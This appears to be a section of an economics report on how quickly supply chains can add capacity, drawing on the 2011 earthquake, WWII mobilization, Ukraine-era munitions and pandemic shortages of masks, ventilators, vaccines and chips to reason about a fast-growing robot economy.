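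The third study, *Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks* (Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar, 2015), measures how well firms could substitute other inputs in the first few months. It covers the US subsidiaries of Japanese companies, which relied on Japan for about 22 percent of their inputs by cost. Their imports fell sharply after the earthquake and took until October to recover. Their output, estimated from exports to Canada and Mexico, fell by about the same percentage as their imports.

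Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is zero under a fixed recipe and rises as firms find it easier to replace one input with another. In a simple version of the formula, where other inputs stay constant and a fraction m of the scarce input remains, output falls to

[s × m^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − s)]^(σ/(σ−1))

of its former level, where s is the scarce input's normal share of costs. Suppose that s is 22 percent and half the input disappears. Output falls by 50 percent if σ is zero, by 31 percent if it is 0.2 and by 18 percent if it is 0.5. Boehm and colleagues' fuller model gave an elasticity of 0.2 between Japanese and other materials for the Japanese subsidiaries, and 0.42 to 0.62 for other firms that bought from Japan. Between materials as a whole and the firm's own labour and equipment, it was only 0.03 for the subsidiaries, so extra workers or machines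 would have done almost nothing to make up for missing parts.

The formula also implies that a cheap input matters little until it is almost gone. If an input accounts for 0.1 percent of costs and σ is 0.2, losing half of it cuts output by only 0.4 percent. Losing 90 percent cuts output by 45 percent, and losing 99 percent cuts it by 94 percent. Real firms may not follow the formula at such extremes, but it helps explain why partial shortages often do little damage while losing a sole supplier can stop a factory.

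These elasticities apply over months. Boehm and colleagues warn that any such figure depends on how long firms have to adjust, and the subsidiaries they studied were unusually dependent on Japanese parts. Over a full year, Carvalho and colleagues found that Japanese firms could substitute one supplier's inputs for another's much more easily, with an elasticity slightly above 1. The two studies cover different firms and use different methods, so time may not explain the whole gap. Still, using the near-zero figure in a model of growth over several years would be a mistake.

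### Why buyers didn't see it coming

Toyota knew how much it depended on Aisin. A manager told Reitman that Toyota had taken a calculated risk in relying on one source because large-scale production made the valves cheaper, but that it had not considered fire. Nishiguchi and Beaudet add that a car has more than 30,000 parts, too many to hold a safety stock of each. Customs data likewise showed Taiwan's growing dependence on Qatar years before the war.

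The pigment and the nylon were less visible because they were several tiers up the supply chain. A carmaker can buy paint from three companies without knowing that all three use pigment from the same plant. If each paint company independently had a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year, the chance of losing all three would be one in a million. If they all depend on a pigment plant that has a 1 percent chance of failing, the chance of losing all three is at least one in a hundred.

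Carmakers seldom have contracts with firms beyond the first tier, and suppliers have reasons to keep their own sources secret, since a customer who knows them could buy direct or copy the recipe. A purchasing manager negotiating over a control unit that costs hundreds of dollars also has little reason to ask who made a three-cent diode inside it. Someone with access to every supplier's records could fairly easily find many of the sources they share, so carmakers don't know about them largely because firms guard information.

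### Failures that stay small

Famous disruptions make industry look more fragile than it is, because failures that customers barely notice get little coverage. Chip and electronics plants had several fires in the second half of 2026 alone. One on the roof of a Taiwanese chip factory had no major effect on production, according to *Vanguard says Taoyuan fab fire did not disrupt production* (Chen, 2026). Another hit a site with less than 10 percent of its owner's capacity, and the company expected to restart lines within two weeks, according to *Episil-Precision fire hits under 10% of capacity* (Huang, 2026).

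After a July fire at an Italian wafer plant, the owner needed eight weeks to restart part of the site (Chen, 2026, *GlobalWafers partially resumes Italy plant, restarts EPI production*). In November, a fire at a Panasonic plant in Taiwan killed two workers and could affect about 4 percent of the world's high-end circuit-board laminate (Evertiq, 2026, *Two dead after Panasonic CCL plant fire*). The trade press covered both fires, but smaller ones usually leave no public record.

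Stoppages at Toyota tend to be short. After an explosion at an affiliate's steel plant in 2016, Toyota halted its factories from 8 to 13 February, according to S&P Global's *Earthquakes halt Japanese automakers' domestic output, with potential effect on overseas production*. An explosion at another supplier in 2023 affected 13 production lines for ten days, according to Collision Repair Magazine's *Pausing production*.

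Barrot and Sauvagnat largely avoid this bias because they chose disasters by their direct damage, not by what happened to customers. Their average therefore includes suppliers whose customers didn't notice the disruption. The Aisin case may create the opposite bias, because business researchers study it for its remarkable recovery.

### A lost plant and a growing economy

A sudden loss and rapid growth can create the same gap between supply and demand. Losing a share q of an input leaves users with 1 − q of what they want. If supply instead stays constant while the economy grows, users reach the same point after

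years = doubling time × log₂(1 ÷ (1 − q))

For an economy that doubles every year, losing 30 percent of the world's helium supply creates the same shortage as about six months of growth with no new supply. Losing half the world's neon is equivalent to a year of such growth, and losing 4 percent of high-end laminate to about three weeks. An economy growing this fast would therefore face shortages as severe as the helium one in many inputs within months if their makers did not expand.

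Growth gives makers and buyers more warning than a fire does. But the disruption from a fire ends when the damaged plant reopens, while growth keeps raising the amount of the input needed.

The Aisin recovery also relied on resources that a growing economy might be unable to spare. Denso sent some of its other work to outside firms to free its machining centres, and toolmakers diverted machines from other customers. This shifted machining capacity to the valve without adding much to the total. Hundreds of machining centres were available because only one small part was missing, but if many parts ran short together, their makers would compete for the same machines.

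Repairs give a better idea of how fast new capacity could arrive. Evonik rebuilt its unit in eight or nine months, compared with two years for many new plants. If a chemical maker could add a second unit that quickly, it could double its capacity in less than a year. But Evonik was rebuilding a single unit on an established site, with trained staff and customers who urgently needed its product. In a fast-growing economy, thousands of plants would need reactors, pumps and control systems at the same time.

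## Small inputs in wartime mobilization

The United States had to equip thousands of plants at once when it armed for the Second World War. Monthly munitions output grew from $500 million in 1940 to more than $5 billion in 1944, according to *War Production in 1944*, a report by the War Production Board, which directed American industry. Output doubled roughly every 14 months. Shortages occurred at almost every step, but the input that limited production kept changing. At first the country lacked factories and machine tools. Once the tools were running, they used metal faster than the mills could produce it. After the mills expanded, plants waited for bearings, valves, small electric motors or crankshafts. In the first 20 months after the country entered the war, more items missed their production schedules than met them.

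### Machine tools

When aircraft makers began ordering machine tools in volume in February 1940, most toolmakers resisted pressure to expand and wanted to ration their customers instead, according to TIME's *1940, The First Year of War Economy*. After the First World War, a glut of used machines had competed with new ones for years. British buyers took about a fifth of output in 1940.

| Year | US machine-tool output, current dollars |
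|---|---|
| 1939 | $200 million |
| 1940 | $450 million |
| 1941 | $775 million |
| 1942 | about $1.3 billion |
| 1943 | about $1.2 billion |
| 1944 | about $0.5 billion |

The figures for 1940 and 1941 come from TIME's *Tooling up for 44-54?*, while TIME's *$2,000,000,000 Worth of Tools* puts 1941 deliveries at $840 million. Output rose more than sixfold in the three years to 1942, doubling about every 13 months, although higher prices account for part of the increase. This was much faster than the industry's peacetime growth, and it matched the maximum rate in the earlier calculation for an industry that normally needs 10 percent of its own output and keeps every machine it makes. Wartime toolmakers shipped most of their machines to other industries, but they could still grow this fast partly because they started with idle capacity, ran longer hours and sent work to outside machine shops.

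The government reduced the toolmakers' risk with "pool orders", promising to buy standard machines before it knew which factory would need them. In 1942 it also reserved three quarters of each maker's output for the armed services and their contractors. The War Production Board asked for $166 million of tools a month that year, but the industry's average output fell short of that. In December the industry still had more than $1 billion of unfilled orders, or nine months' work, according to Wairarapa Times-Age's *Machine Tools* (1942).

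The general shortage of machine tools ended in 1943, when most of the new war plants had their equipment, but shortages of particular machines came back whenever military needs changed. In 1944, for example, production of Navy rockets and heavy artillery ammunition fell behind because their makers could not get enough machine tools.

### Synthetic rubber

By April 1942 Japan had cut off almost all US supplies of natural rubber. Field (2025), in *The World War II U.S. Rubber Famine*, argues that many people had foreseen the danger but the country had done little to stockpile rubber, grow other rubber plants or develop a synthetic industry. In May 1941 the government had ordered plants with a capacity of just 40,000 long tons (1,016 kilograms each) of synthetic rubber a year. During the first half of 1942 it raised the planned capacity to 805,000.

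American synthetic rubber output rose from 8,000 long tons in 1941 to 753,000 in 1944, the War Production Board reports. Most of it was GR-S, made from the chemicals butadiene and styrene. The Polymer Science Learning Center puts GR-S production at 3,721 tons in 1942, 182,259 in 1943 and 670,268 in 1944. The new plants took one to two years to make much difference. German firms had already shown that this kind of rubber worked, so American engineers had to scale up a known process. An input that nobody knew how to make would probably have taken longer.

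Stocks and lower consumption covered the gap. The natural rubber stockpile fell from a peak of 633,000 long tons in 1942 to 140,000 at the start of 1944. To save tyres, the Rubber Survey Committee, which advised the government, recommended a national speed limit of 35 miles an hour and an average of at most 5,000 miles a year per car. It also called for nationwide petrol rationing, because drivers with less petrol would wear out fewer tyres.

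Synthetic rubber also created new shortages. Its makers needed petroleum that refiners wanted for aviation fuel, so some plants made butadiene, a key ingredient, from alcohol instead. Large tyres still required natural rubber. By late 1944, tyre makers were also competing for steel wire with makers of communications wire and wire rope.

### Quartz crystals and diamond dies

Military radios needed a much smaller input, thin quartz plates that kept them on the right frequency. For a common type of plate, the frequency depends on thickness:

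frequency in megahertz ≈ 1.66 ÷ thickness in millimetres

An 8-megahertz plate is about 0.21 mm thick. To set its frequency to within 0.02 percent, the maker must control the thickness to within about 0.04 micrometres, which is finer than the tolerances in robot gears.

Before the war, American workshops made roughly 100,000 quartz plates for radios a year. At the wartime peak they made more than two million a month, over 200 times the prewar rate. They used X-rays to find the crystal's orientation, cut it with diamond saws and lapped the slices in batches. Many early plates drifted off frequency because grinding had damaged the surface. Etching away the damaged layer with acid largely solved this and also let workers adjust the thickness precisely.

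The small quantities made this growth easier. A year's finished plates weighed only a few tonnes, although cutting wasted much of the raw quartz. Nearly all of the raw quartz came from Brazil. Buyers also learned to use smaller and less perfect stones than they had first demanded.

Diamond dies followed a similar course. These are small drilled diamonds that manufacturers pull fine wire through to reduce its diameter. American firms had relied on European dies before the war, but by 1944 the new US industry was making more than the country needed.

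### Steering production with three metals

At first the government controlled scarce materials by giving urgent orders higher priority ratings. Agencies issued so many high ratings that a factory with a top-priority order could still find that the metal had gone to other top-priority orders. The Controlled Materials Plan replaced these open-ended claims with fixed quantities.

The War Production Board's *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942) covered carbon and alloy steel, copper and aluminium. Manufacturers submitted bills of materials showing how much metal each product took, and government agencies added up what their programmes would need. The Board compared the totals with expected supply and gave each agency a quarterly allotment. Fourteen agencies took part, including the Army, the Navy and the Maritime Commission (U.S. Naval Institute, 1943). The plan took partial effect in April 1943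 and full effect in July.

For each metal, the total could not exceed supply:

a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ ≤ metal available

Here x is the planned output of each product and a is the metal needed per unit. If a truck takes three tonnes of steel, an agency with 30,000 tonnes for trucks can order at most 10,000, and to order more it has to order less of something else. The agency passed its allotment to the truck maker, which passed part of it to the makers of axles and other parts made specially for the truck. Makers of many standard products applied separately to the War Production Board, using its lists of product classes.

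Without setting the output of every part, planners could influence thousands of products through three metals, because almost every weapon, vehicle and machine contained at least one of them. Grey-iron castings for engines and trucks provide a partial test, since the plan did not cover them. Orders for castings piled up in 1944, as steel orders had before the plan began.

A factory could have enough steel for bearings but too few grinding machines to make them. The Board therefore scheduled deliveries of some components and machine tools individually, and assigned separate teams of troubleshooters to landing craft and trucks. A robot economy could likewise manage bulk materials using a few totals, but it would need a separate way to find small inputs whose makers had no spare capacity.

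### The raids on Schweinfurt

On 17 August 1943, American bombers attacked the ball-bearing works at Schweinfurt in Bavaria. The area made about half of Germany's ball and roller bearings. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945), which examined company records after the war, concluded that planners were right to think German arms makers could not do without bearings. Schweinfurt's output in September was 35 percent of its level before the raid. If other plants maintained their output, Germany's total bearing production fell by about a third.

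A second large raid on 14 October again caused severe damage, but the attackers lost 62 of their 228 bombers and did not return to Schweinfurt for four months. In that time the Germans moved production to other sites, under an official who could requisition whatever workers and materials he needed. The move was easier because the bombs had damaged machine tools much less than buildings. Designers replaced the scarcest bearings with other types where they could. Output was back to its earlier level by autumn 1944.

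Stocks covered much of the gap. If a third of supply is missing, a stock equal to three months' normal use lasts nine months. Imports from Sweden helped less, since they met only about 10 percent of Germany's needs and some were already arriving before the raids. A larger share of Germany's bearings came from Swedish-owned factories inside the country, including much of Schweinfurt's bearing industry.

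The United States Strategic Bombing Survey found no evidence that the raids had "any measurable effect on essential war production". Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, later wrote that sustained attacks would have stopped arms production within four months. Harrison and Voth (2025) warn in *War of attrition* that German officials had no clear reason to tell the truth. Still, the Survey studied a campaign with a long pause, so its finding does not disprove Speer's claim about sustained attacks.

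Germany relocated 4,100 factories of all kinds in the year to November 1944, which used more than 70 percent of its available construction materials. Harrison and Voth add that the new sites were less efficient, needed larger stocks and depended more on the railways. According to German sources, dispersal caused the loss of up to half the potential output of Messerschmitt fighters between mid-1943 and early 1944.

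### Essential goods and essential uses

The economist Mancur Olson used Schweinfurt to argue that few goods are essential, although some of their uses are. In his 1963 book on wartime shortages, he wrote that it is "the type of use that distinguishes a necessity from a luxury". As Mark Harrison explains Olson's argument in a VoxEU column, German designers had put ball bearings in many machines that could run on plain bearings, in which a shaft slides on a smooth surface. They could switch those machines to plain bearings and save ball bearings for the uses that needed them.

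Olson criticised planners who chose bombing targets by assuming that industries need inputs in fixed proportions, because in practice users short of an input give up its least valuable uses first. Olson made the same point about food in Britain, where imports in 1942 were half their early-war rate, but home production rose and calories per person stayed roughly constant.

If a share w of an input goes to uses that people can give up, ending those uses creates headroom even when supply is fixed:

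headroom = 1 ÷ (1 − w)

If half the supply of an input goes to dispensable uses, redirecting it lets essential uses double, and if 90 percent does, they can grow tenfold, or a little over three doublings. The same gain can't be repeated, so an economy that keeps doubling eventually needs more of the input or a different design.

Germany's wartime nitrogen supply shows the limit of diverting a scarce input from civilian use. Chemical plants turned nitrogen into both fertiliser and explosives, and farming was due to receive 54 percent of the supply in the 1943–44 crop year. Bombing cut monthly production from about 75,000 tonnes in early 1944 to 20,000 by the end of the year, according to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey. That loss of 73 percent was larger than farming's entire share. The government at first protected explosives by taking nitrogen from farmers, but once it had taken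 nearly all of their share, explosives production fell too, and factories began filling some shells partly with rock salt.

Olson expected substitution to work mainly in rich economies and when only part of the supply was missing. He used German fuel to illustrate the limits of substitution. Synthetic oil plants made 316,000 tonnes a month before the main attacks in 1944 and 17,000 in September. Bombers hit these plants again whenever they restarted, so as many as 350,000 workers could not keep them running for long. The slack that helped Germany replace its bearings was also running out by then. The Schweinfurt case is good evidence against treating every input as indispensable, but it doesn't show that an economy can replace many inputs at once.

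### How much faster output grew

Denain and Rivière compared yearly growth in output before and after six sudden jumps in demand. The last column of the table shows the doubling time implied by the growth rate after each jump.

| Product | Yearly multiplier before | Yearly multiplier after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 6 months |
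| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1 | 4.65 | 5 months |
| First-person-view drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 2.5 years |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1 | 1.7 | 16 months |

Denain and Rivière divide the annual growth multiplier after each jump by the one before it. For fighter planes, 2.8 ÷ 1.25 is about 2.2. They treat 1.4 to 2.2 as the typical range, which leaves out rubber at 4.65 and drones at 1.2. Production of four-legged robots was doubling every ten months, or growing 2.3-fold a year. Multiplying that 2.3 by 1.4 to 2.2 gives about 3.2- to 5-fold a year, and they conclude that output could double every five to eight months. They estimate doubling times of 10 to 16 months for robot arms, wheeled robots and drones.

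There is no obvious reason why a jump in demand should multiply an industry's growth by a similar factor however fast it was already growing. An industry with a lot of idle capacity could speed up much more than one already running at full capacity. All six cases also involve products whose output rose, so they may make rapid expansion look easier than it is. Denain and Rivière say the cases could be too optimistic or too pessimistic for robots.

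Wartime munitions output also grew quickly partly because car factories switched to making tanks and aircraft, which freed steel, workers and floor space. From 1940 to 1944, US munitions output rose tenfold, but steel ingot production rose by only a third. The rapid growth in tank production is therefore weak evidence that steelworks, bearing plants and toolmakers could all grow as fast.

### Shells and missiles since 2022

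The war in Ukraine tested how fast arms makers could expand without converting whole economies. The US Army was buying about 14,000 standard 155-millimetre artillery shells a month when Russia invaded in 2022. Output reached about 40,000 a month by early 2025, which implies a doubling time of roughly two years. The Army missed its target of 100,000 a month by late 2025. The European Commission put EU capacity at one million shells a year in January 2024 and aimed for two million by the end of 2025, though capacity can exceed output.

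A shell needs explosive inside its steel body and propellant to fire it. In 2024 the European Commission divided about €500 million among ammunition projects. Roughly €248 million went to propellant powder and €124 million to explosives, the two inputs it had identified as the main bottlenecks, compared with €90 million for shells.

The United States stopped making TNT, a common shell explosive, in the 1980s and came to depend on imports, notably from Poland. In November 2024 the Army awarded a $435 million contract for a new plant in Kentucky, with production expected around 2028. Because the chemistry of TNT has long been well understood, much of the delay comes from designing and building a plant that can make it safely.

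Most gun propellant contains nitrocellulose, which is made by treating cotton fibres or wood pulp with nitric and sulphuric acids. Manufacturers wash and boil the product repeatedly, because leftover acid can make it unstable. Europe has bought much of its cotton for nitrocellulose from China. At about 10 kilograms per shell, two million shells a year need some 20,000 tonnes of propellant, while the world grows around 25 million tonnes of cotton annually. Plants that can handle the reaction are much scarcer than fibre. In 2025 the German arms maker Rheinmetall agreed to buy Hagedorn-NC, which made nitrocellulose for lacquers and other civilian products, and planned to convert its plant to supply propellant production.

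Solid-fuel missiles need ammonium perchlorate, which supplies the oxygen to burn the fuel and often makes up about 70 percent of the propellant by weight. The United States had two producers until 1988, when one of their plants exploded in Nevada. AMPAC, in Utah, later became the only large domestic supplier. In 2025 it announced a $100 million investment to raise capacity by more than half. If missile output doubled every year, a 50 percent increase in capacity would support only about seven months of growth.

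The investment is small compared with missile budgets, equal to the price of about 25 Patriot interceptors at around $4 million each. Suppliers hesitate, as the American toolmakers did in 1940, to build plants that could stand idle after a war. To give manufacturers more certainty, the US government reached a seven-year agreement with Lockheed Martin in January 2026 to raise production of its most advanced Patriot interceptor from about 600 to 2,000 a year.

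### How a robot economy would differ

Wartime governments could close civilian production lines, reserve machine tools and decide who received steel. A robot economy might have no comparable authority, but steady demand would remove one cause of wartime shortages, which was abrupt changes in demand. In the summer of 1944, American firms expected peace and ran down their stocks of aluminium sheet and scrap steel, then ran short of both when the fighting intensified in December.

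Robots would also relieve labour shortages. By 1944, foundries, tyre plants and textile mills lacked workers, and the armed forces released some skilled soldiers to return to industry. The War Production Board treated labour as a problem in almost every part of production that year. But more workers would have helped less in 1940, when plants were waiting for machine tools, or in 1942, when the rubber plants did not yet exist.

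Conversion would be the harder advantage to reproduce. The US economy grew by 52 percent between 1939 and 1944, according to *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*, a rate that doubles output about every eight years. Arms output grew much faster because the country moved machines, materials and people into it from other work. As robot makers grew, they would have less and less outside production to convert.

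## How fast suppliers added capacity during the pandemic

Masks, ventilators, vaccines and car chips all ran short between 2020 and 2022. China's mask output grew tenfold in about two months, but the largest contract chipmaker took a year to raise its output of microcontrollers by about 60 percent. A plant the chipmaker announced during the shortage opened after the shortage had ended.

### Steps from decision to full output

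A company that adds capacity has to decide to invest, prepare a site and building, wait for equipment, install it, qualify the output and bring the yield up to normal. Building work and equipment delivery can run at the same time. Installation usually needs both, and a buyer can't qualify a line's output until the line has made some. The shortest schedule is therefore:

time = decision + the longer of building and equipment delivery + installation + qualification + rise to normal yield

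Suppose the decision takes three months, the building 12, the equipment nine, installation two, qualification four and the rise to normal yield three. The total is 24 months, because the equipment is made and delivered during construction. If the company instead moves into an existing building that is ready in two months, it saves ten months on the building but finishes only three months earlier, because it has to wait for the equipment.

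A company can also build before it knows whether it will need the capacity. Vaccine developers normally wait for the results of their final trial before setting up production, since most candidates fail. In 2020 the US government paid several of them to set up production during the trials. According to Bown and Bollyky (2021), in *How COVID-19 vaccine supply chains emerged in the midst of a pandemic*, this approach meant spending more than $3 billion on candidates that US regulators had not approved by July 2021. It also allowed developers whose vaccines worked to deliver doses as soon as regulators authorised them.

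### Masks

A surgical mask has a filter between an inner and an outer layer. Machines weld the layers together with ultrasound and attach the ear loops. China could make 20 million masks a day in January 2020, 116 million by the end of February and possibly 200 million by the end of March, according to the OECD's *The face mask global value chain in the COVID-19 outbreak*.

Assembly expanded quickly because the machines are fairly simple. One machine running around the clock at 100 masks a minute makes 144,000 a day, so about 670 machines could account for the whole increase up to the end of February. The carmaker BYD built its own machines. It set up a task force with more than 3,000 engineers in late January, had production lines running by 8 February and was making five million masks a day by mid-March, according to Filtration News' *Filter media players step up in the fight against COVID-19*.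 It was also making five to ten new mask machines a day.

The limit then became the filter, which is made of melt-blown fabric. Manufacturers make this fabric by using hot air to blow molten polypropylene, a common plastic, through tiny holes. The filaments can be less than a thousandth of a millimetre thick, and an electric charge helps them catch particles. China produced 53,500 tonnes of the fabric in 2018, according to Yicai Global, or about 147 tonnes a day. A mask uses about a gram, so this was enough for 147 million masks a day if all of it went into masks. That was about seven times the number being made in January, but by the end of February mask production had grown enough to use most of the fabric. Medical Xpress (2020) reported that the price of the fabric had risen from 10,000 to 480,000 yuan a tonne.

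To make more fabric, companies needed more melt-blown lines. Lines from Reicofil, a major German supplier, cost more than €3.8 million each, according to KPBS (2020). Delivery normally took about half a year. The hardest part to make is the die, a steel block with rows of very fine holes that few workshops could drill accurately. In mid-March, Caixin Global (2020) reported that a lack of specialist equipment was likely to keep masks scarce.

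Some Chinese companies added lines much faster than the usual delivery time. The state oil company Sinopec announced on 24 February that it would build ten. By early May, it planned to have 16 running by the end of the month, making 35 tonnes a day in total (Beijing Review, 2020). In about three months, it would have added capacity equal to almost a quarter of China's 2018 output.

### Ventilators

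A ventilator has many more parts than a mask. Ventec Life Systems, a small American company, assembled its ventilators by hand from about 700 components (ASME, *Automaker Supply Chains Breathe Life into Ventilators*). In March 2020 it was making 200 a month. Its chief executive told Fortune (2020) that increasing output to 1,000 or more a month would take government money, partly to pay parts suppliers.

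General Motors (GM) offered the ventilator maker Ventec a closed plant in Kokomo, Indiana, and access to its own suppliers. Within days of a meeting on 20 March, GM had a plan to source every part, according to Supply Chain Dive. Car suppliers already made castings, mouldings and circuit boards, so many could adapt their equipment. GM began mass production in April and expected to ship about 600 ventilators that month (Just Auto). Its contract was for 6,132 by 1 June and 30,000 by the end of August, according to House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats. GM finished the order roughly on time, which required about 8,000 ventilators a month over the summer, or 40 times Ventec's earlier rate.

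Officials took almost as long to agree on an order as GM took to start production. The US emergency agency hesitated over a $1 billion proposal for up to 80,000 ventilators, with several hundred million dollars due upfront. The health department signed a smaller contract on 8 April, 19 days after the first meeting.

In Britain the main obstacle to making more ventilators was regulatory approval. Approving a new ventilator normally takes 18 to 24 months, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into how government increased the number of ventilators* (2020). The regulator tried to approve designs in weeks, and the government paid for work on many at once without knowing which would pass. The four designs it eventually ordered were all existing ones or modifications of them. Officials believed five new designs could also have passed given more time.

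British manufacturers had built about 200 of these ventilators by mid-April and 12,300 by the end of June, a rate of about 1,100 a week between those dates. Before the pandemic, the makers of the two main designs had produced 50 to 60 a week. Most of the ventilators arrived after the first wave of infections had peaked.

### mRNA vaccines

Manufacturers make mRNA vaccines by using enzymes to copy a DNA template into mRNA inside a steel vessel lined with a disposable plastic bag. They then filter the mRNA, wrap it in tiny lipid (fat) particles, and put it in vials. Vaccine production can take more than 100 critical components, and a shortage of any one can stop it, according to the National Academies' *Globally Resilient Supply Chains for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza Vaccines* (2022).

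In November 2020 Pfizer and BioNTech cut their production target for the year from 100 million doses to 50 million, according to Scientific American. Some early batches of raw materials had failed to meet the required standard. In 2021 the two companies supplied more than 2.3 billion doses, according to *Covid-19 vaccine supply chains and the Defense Production Act* (Bown 2022). American plants making the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines had supplied about 103 million doses by the end of February 2021, more than 360 million by the end of June and about 900 million by the end of the year.

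Lipids were an early limit on mRNA vaccine production because nobody had needed these ones in such quantities before. *Unpacking the mRNA Supply Chain* (Lopes de Abreu, Mpande and colleagues, 2026) reports that shortages of lipids and other inputs affected vaccine supply around the world in early 2021. Pfizer and BioNTech first bought lipids from the British company Croda. They later added the German chemical makers Evonik and Merck KGaA as suppliers, and Pfizer began making some of the lipids itself.

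Filters also ran short, and Pfizer recycled them to make its supply last. The US government had given its contracts with five other developers a priority rating, which put their orders ahead of Pfizer's in suppliers' queues. Pfizer got the same rating in December 2020, which helped Pfizer but did not increase the total supply of filters.

The shortage of disposable bags lasted longer. Medical Xpress (2021) describes bags as the first shortage in the mRNA process. Several suppliers were expanding, but in May 2021 many customers said they were still waiting 10 to 12 months for bags, while ABEC, an American supplier, could deliver in 16 to 18 weeks. If making and delivering bags typically took as long as it did at ABEC, most of the longer wait was time in a queue.

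AstraZeneca's efforts to speed up its expansion may have worsened such shortages. More than 20 sites made its vaccine, and each used about 50 consumable items. Pall, which supplied equipment for the project, said that designing each site separately would have required more than 1,000 different parts, so the sites used standard ones. This made new plants easier to start, but it left many of them dependent on the same few suppliers.

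Vaccine makers saved time by using existing buildings. BioNTech bought a working plant in Marburg, Germany, in autumn 2020 and opened it for vaccine production in February 2021. The American company Merck (unrelated to Merck KGaA) took seven months to prepare a vial-filling line for Johnson & Johnson, and a second plant it was converting produced nothing in 2021. In May 2021, BioNTech announced a new factory in Singapore, which it expected to take until 2023. Public Citizen's *How to Make Enough Vaccine for the World in One Year* assumes that mRNA production lines can be built, equipped, validated and started in six months. The Marburg plant suggests that six months is possible with a suitable building and trained staff, but it looks optimistic for a new site.

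Output per plant also changed after production began. Pfizer cut the time to make a batch from 110 days to 60 and reported in February 2021 that output had doubled in a month. European regulators let users draw six doses instead of five from each vial, which increased supply by 20 percent with no new equipment. Poor manufacturing practices led to a four-month shutdown at a Baltimore plant run by Emergent BioSolutions. About 300 million doses of two other vaccines were thrown away because they were contaminated or had expired.

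### Car chips

Carmakers cut their chip orders in spring 2020, when car sales collapsed, and chipmakers sold the capacity to makers of computers and other electronics. Car sales recovered within months, but the capacity was no longer free. The US Commerce Department found that chip plants ran at more than 90 percent of capacity from the second quarter of 2020 through 2021. Even a plant that could reach 100 percent could have produced at most about 11 percent more. Demand was up to 20 percent above its pre-pandemic level, according to Electronic Design's *U.S. Warns Chip Shortage to Last Into Late 2022 as Inventories Dip* (2022).

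TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, raised its output of microcontrollers by about 60 percent in 2021, to roughly 30 percent above the 2019 level. It did this largely by shifting wafer capacity from other products.

Many car chips come from old plants that process 200-millimetre wafers. New machines for these plants were hard to find because toolmakers had mostly moved on to equipment for 300-millimetre wafers. Building new plants for such chips also made little financial sense. A plant that cost $2 billion and made 30,000 wafers a month would add about $560 to the cost of each wafer if its owner expected ten years of demand, and about $2,800 if the owner counted on only two. A competitor that paid off its equipment years ago would not have this cost. Chipmakers announced $382 billion of investment in response to the shortage, but the research firm IHS Markit estimated that only 6 percent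 of it would help with the older kinds of chip that carmakers needed.

TSMC's plant in Kumamoto, Japan, which the government subsidised, did suit carmakers. TSMC announced it in November 2021 and began construction in April 2022. The building was ready around the end of 2023, and volume production began in December 2024, 37 months after the announcement.

### Why shortages move upstream

The table compares how much output increased in the four cases. All four relied partly on existing factories, so the figures do not show how fast whole supply chains can grow.

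| Product | Increase in output | Time | What limited output, roughly in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masks in China | 10-fold | 2 months | Assembly, melt-blown fabric, melt-blown lines |
| Ventec ventilators | 40-fold | About 5 months | Hand assembly, the size of the order, parts |
| Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine | About 46-fold, from the 2020 target | 1 year | Raw materials and lipids, filters, bags |
| TSMC microcontrollers | 1.6-fold | 1 year | Wafer capacity, then new plants |

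Relieving one shortage exposes the next, which is often further upstream because final assembly tends to need the least specialised equipment. Thousands of factories could weld masks, far fewer could make the filter fabric, and only a handful of companies made the production lines for that fabric. These companies are small because their customers, like buyers of grinders, seldom need new machines.

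The shortages spread only so far upstream. To make 200 million masks a day, China needed about 200 tonnes of polypropylene a day for the filters, roughly a thousandth of the daily output of the world's plastics industry. GM found many ventilator parts in the car industry, which was much larger than the ventilator industry. A shortage can stop spreading when it reaches an input that many other industries already buy in bulk, but only if those industries are not growing just as fast.

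### Orders placed several times over

Small changes in consumer demand can cause much larger changes in the orders that firms further upstream receive, which economists call the bullwhip effect. Suppose a shop sells 100 boxes of masks a week and keeps four weeks' stock. When sales rise to 110, it orders 150 boxes: 110 to replace what it sold and 40 to bring its stock back up to four weeks' sales. If its wholesaler follows the same rule and treats the new orders as permanent, it orders 150 boxes to replace what it sold and 200 more for stock. A 10 percent rise in the shop's sales has then raised the factory's orders from 100 boxes to 350. If sales stay at 110, the shop's orders fall back to 110 the following week.

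Rationing makes the distortion worse. A buyer who needs 100 chips and expects to get half of any order has good reason to ask for 200. Another may order 100 from each of three suppliers, planning to cancel two of the orders, so together the suppliers receive orders for 300. If they build for 300, most of the new capacity will stand idle. When suppliers know that buyers do this, they doubt every large order, including the genuine ones. In 2021 TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, concluded that someone in the supply chain was accumulating chips. The American chipmaker Microchip offered priority to customers who committed to a year of orders they couldn't cancel.

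Vaccine developers also reserved capacity they turned out not to need. CureVac, a German company, arranged for other firms to produce up to a billion doses of its vaccine a year. The vaccine then gave disappointing results in its final trial, and the capacity went to waste, according to Bown. In July 2021 the vaccine funder CEPI and its partners set up a marketplace for passing unused supplies to manufacturers that were short of them.

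Government forecasts were unreliable too. On 12 February 2020, British officials estimated that hospitals might need 59,000 ventilators. They raised the figure to 90,000 in early March, then cut it to 17,500 on 24 March and 6,200 on 8 April, according to WiredGov's *Government “lost a crucial month” in “underprepared, slow” ventilators response*. A parts maker that relied on the early March estimate would have planned for almost 15 times as many ventilators as one that waited for the 8 April estimate.

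### After demand fell

By mid-September 2020 the British government had sent hospitals only about 2,150 of the ventilators it had acquired, and most of the rest were in warehouses. The government also expected to spend £113 million on designs, parts and factory capacity for ventilators it never bought. The official inquiry's report on pandemic purchasing, *Module 5 Report* (Hallett, 2026), found that UK governments had wasted almost £10 billion of the £14.9 billion they spent on masks, gowns and other protective equipment.

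Companies in the West announced many more melt-blown lines in early 2020 than they would install, according to Nonwovens Industry. Some investors lacked funding and others lost interest, and an industry consultant expected part of the new capacity to be surplus. Makers of bags and filters had a similar experience in 2023, when their sales fell as customers used up their stockpiles.

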